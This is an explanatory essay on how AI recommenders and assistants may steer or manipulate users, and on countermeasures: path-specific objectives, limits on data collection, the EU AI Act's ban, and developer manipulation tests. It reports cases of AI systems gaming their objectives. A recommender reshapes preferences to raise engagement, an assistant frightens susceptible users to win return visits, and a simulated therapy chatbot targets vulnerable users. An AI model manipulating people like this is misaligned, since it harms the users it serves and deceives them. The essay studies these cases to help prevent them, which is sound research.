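The extra terms reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The recommender with these terms served people well by their original standards, whereas the one without them changed people, with results worth roughly nothing by those standards. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that changing people would increase engagement, the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much the terms would help in real services.

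A real company would have to estimate those preferences. When the researchers replaced the true preferences with a model learned from past clicks, it ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the engagement-only one, putting the total of its three scores at 7.17 when it was really 3.36. The penalty is also meant to avoid changing people, but to apply it the company has to predict how each recommender would change them, which means building much of the reaction model that steering needs.

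The hardest choice is the baseline for measuring changes in a person's preferences. Using their initial preferences penalizes a tutor for awakening an interest in algebra, and an adviser for correcting a false belief about a medicine. Using their natural preferences requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. Random recommendations can approximate this for a video site, but random replies from a chatbot wouldn't show how someone's opinions would have developed. The alternative might be no assistant, a rival's assistant or a talk with a friend, and each would give a different measure of influence. In their later comparison of eight objectives, Carroll and colleagues used the no-assistant baseline, a system that does nothing.

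### Withholding the reward that flows through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't punish change. They remove the reward for causing it. The designer first marks part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what state it ought to be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. If Z is the delicate part, a is the action under consideration and ā is a harmless default action, then:

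ordinary objective: reward(a, Z after a)

path-specific objective: reward(a, Z after ā)

The program still gets credit for what its action achieves, but the calculation uses the beliefs the person would have had after the default action.

The researchers illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific robot evaluates each route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path, because it still responds to events it had no incentive to cause.

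The same method applies to the earlier assistant that was rewarded for return visits. For a movable user, hinting that people can't cope alone raised the probability of a return visit from 0.5 to 0.82. If the user's anxiety is marked as delicate, the score is calculated as if the user were as calm as they would have been after an ordinary reply. The hint then scores no more than 0.5, so training gives it no advantage over an ordinary reply.

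The result depends on which parts of the user's state the designer marks as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues, in a test with a simulated recommender, treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair to build loyalty through good service. Under that choice, an assistant that built loyalty through flattery would still be rewarded. But marking everything in the user's mind as delicate would deny a language tutor any credit for a pupil who came back because she was making progress.

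The method also works only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. The simulated users weren't stable, since they became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific recommenders slowed the drift in preferences without losing much accuracy, but preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. A real service could radicalize people without any incentive to do so if the articles that best matched their current views also made those views more extreme.

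Finally, the designer has to estimate what the person would have been like after the default action. Experiments alone can't reveal this over several steps, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The choice of ā also raises the baseline problem again, although here a poor baseline misdirects the reward instead of penalizing every change.

### Collecting less and restricting its use

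A company can limit what the program knows without changing its objective. Tempo let people exclude applications and pause recording. A filter on their own computer deleted screenshots that contained details such as card numbers, and another blocked material that the person wouldn't expect to share. Tempo stored screenshots and inferences on the user's machine, but it sent material to Google's cloud for a model to interpret. One participant forgot that the system was running, and people who forget are unlikely to use the pause button.

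Sapkota and colleagues measured the loss from withholding one kind of information, participants' written descriptions of their own circumstances. Participants felt that 87 per cent of strivings reflected their priorities when the description was included, and 73 per cent when it was withheld. They did not measure what their filters removed.

Local storage mainly prevents an operator from pooling many people's records. That could matter a good deal for persuasion, since the reward model that made political chatbots more persuasive was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations. Local storage does little to stop the operator's program from using a person's user model while talking to that person.

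The spreadsheet example shows how restricting data can hurt users who need help. Of every 1,000 users, 280 pause, and 120 of those need help. Of the 280 who pause, 76 also search the menus, and 60 of those need help. With the utilities used earlier, showing the window raises utility by 0.6 for a user who needs it and lowers it by 0.6 for one who doesn't.

| Users' total gain | Program may use the menu search | Program may not |
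|---|---|---|
| Unpaid program (p* = 0.5) | +26.4 | 0 |
| Paid program (p* = 0.25) | −24.0 | −24.0 |

The unpaid program needs the menu search to find the people worth helping, and offers no help without it. The paid program opens the window for all 280 with or without the search data, because even those who pause and don't search have a 0.29 probability of needing help. In this case, the restriction stops the unpaid program from helping its users without protecting users of the paid one.

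A narrower rule would bar an assistant from using an inference in some decisions but not others. It might let the assistant use a customer's money troubles to warn about fees, but not to decide whether to recommend a voucher over a refund. An auditor could check this by changing the assistant's estimate of the customer's finances and seeing whether the recommendation changed. But other facts can stand in for the barred one. The simulated therapy chatbot learned to target vulnerable users by their favourite colour, and then from conversation alone. The rule also has to name the decision precisely, because an assistant that ignored money could not have found the researcher a suit within his budget.

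Designers can also restrict the message, as the Nice Argument Generator's truth test did.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and that the European Commission's guidelines on it, adopted two days later, are not binding. As DLA Piper (2025) summarizes the article, it covers an AI system that:

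- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour
- does so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently
- is reasonably likely to cause significant harm as a result.

Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that all of these conditions must hold. The last one, significant harm, excludes many cases. The chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored eBooks changed what many people chose, but the ban probably wouldn't cover it, because an unwanted free book does little harm. The ban is more likely to cover pressing a payday loan on someone who can't repay it. It is less clear whether small losses spread over millions of customers would count as significant harm.

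Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques requires intent. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, legislators widened the text to include cases where the harmful distortion was an unintended effect. DLA Piper likewise read the draft guidelines as not requiring human intent to deceive. But Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) concludes that the ban covers purposefully manipulative techniques only if the provider or deployer intends to cause significant harm.

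The words "or the effect" favour the broader interpretation, while "purposefully" gives some support to the narrower one. The difference matters most for systems that learn to manipulate users by training on their ratings. These systems can cause harm that no one at the company wanted, so the narrower interpretation could exclude the cases that worry alignment researchers.

Enforcement is still developing. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that in August ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services under closer legal scrutiny. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) describes an addition to Article 5 that took effect on 2 December. It bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Legislators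 are evidently willing to ban more practices, but this addition doesn't concern steering.

### Developers' tests for manipulation

Some developers now test models for manipulation before release. The most detailed public example is the study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which expands on results published with Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, either by talking to the model or by reading cards that favoured one side.

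The researchers measured the model's behaviour separately from its effects on people. They used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate people and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a covert goal. To measure the effects, the researchers recorded changes of opinion and whether people would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus.

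More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on most measures but did not differ significantly from each other. On health, the version told to manipulate changed more people's minds, while the other was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. A developer who only counted manipulative tactics in transcripts would therefore estimate their effect on people poorly. Measuring only opinions wouldn't show whether manipulation or good arguments had changed them.

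Test results from one country may not hold elsewhere. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Simulated conversations also produced more manipulative replies than real ones. The main gap for user modelling is that none of the conditions varied how much information the model had about the user.

Developers can also test the reward used in training. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a preference model, a reward model that scores replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. If the preference model favoured replies that take decisions out of people's hands, such replies should become more common as the number of candidates grows. It showed no strong preference for them. But the researchers warn that if the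 underlying ratings mostly capture momentary satisfaction, training with such a model may not be enough to reduce such replies. The prompts were also synthetic, so the result may not apply to ordinary use.

### Restricting the inference or fixing the objective

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* acknowledges the risk of manipulation but argues that models should still infer what each person prefers. The paid help window supports this position because the payment caused the harm, and removing the evidence of the menu search helped nobody.

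The example of the assistant that frightened users who could be swayed supports limiting the user model. The assistant gained from its frightening hint only when it could tell which users the hint would sway. Without that estimate, the same bad objective would not have caused this kind of harm, and users would have lost no help, because nothing useful depended on the estimate.

Whether to limit the information an assistant gathers about users or rely on its objective depends partly on who can check that objective, and for how long. An operator can change the objective by rewording a prompt, and a new owner may change it if the company is sold. Inferences the assistant stored while it was serving the user will still be there after the change, so people who distrust promises about objectives have good reason to want some information never gathered. However, a language model can infer much of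 that information again from a few messages, so deleting stored data protects people less than it did when programs stored only what their designers had told them to record.

Limiting the use of user models for steering also depends on whether anyone can separate the inferences that help users from the ones that steer them. The Nice Argument Generator used the inference that someone tends to be overconfident to write that person a fuller argument, and an assistant could use the inference that someone is easily frightened to break bad news gently. Assistants can more easily do without a log of which appeals have worked on a person. A spreadsheet assistant or a travel agent doesn't need one, and someone who wants a fitness coach to keep such a log can agree to it.
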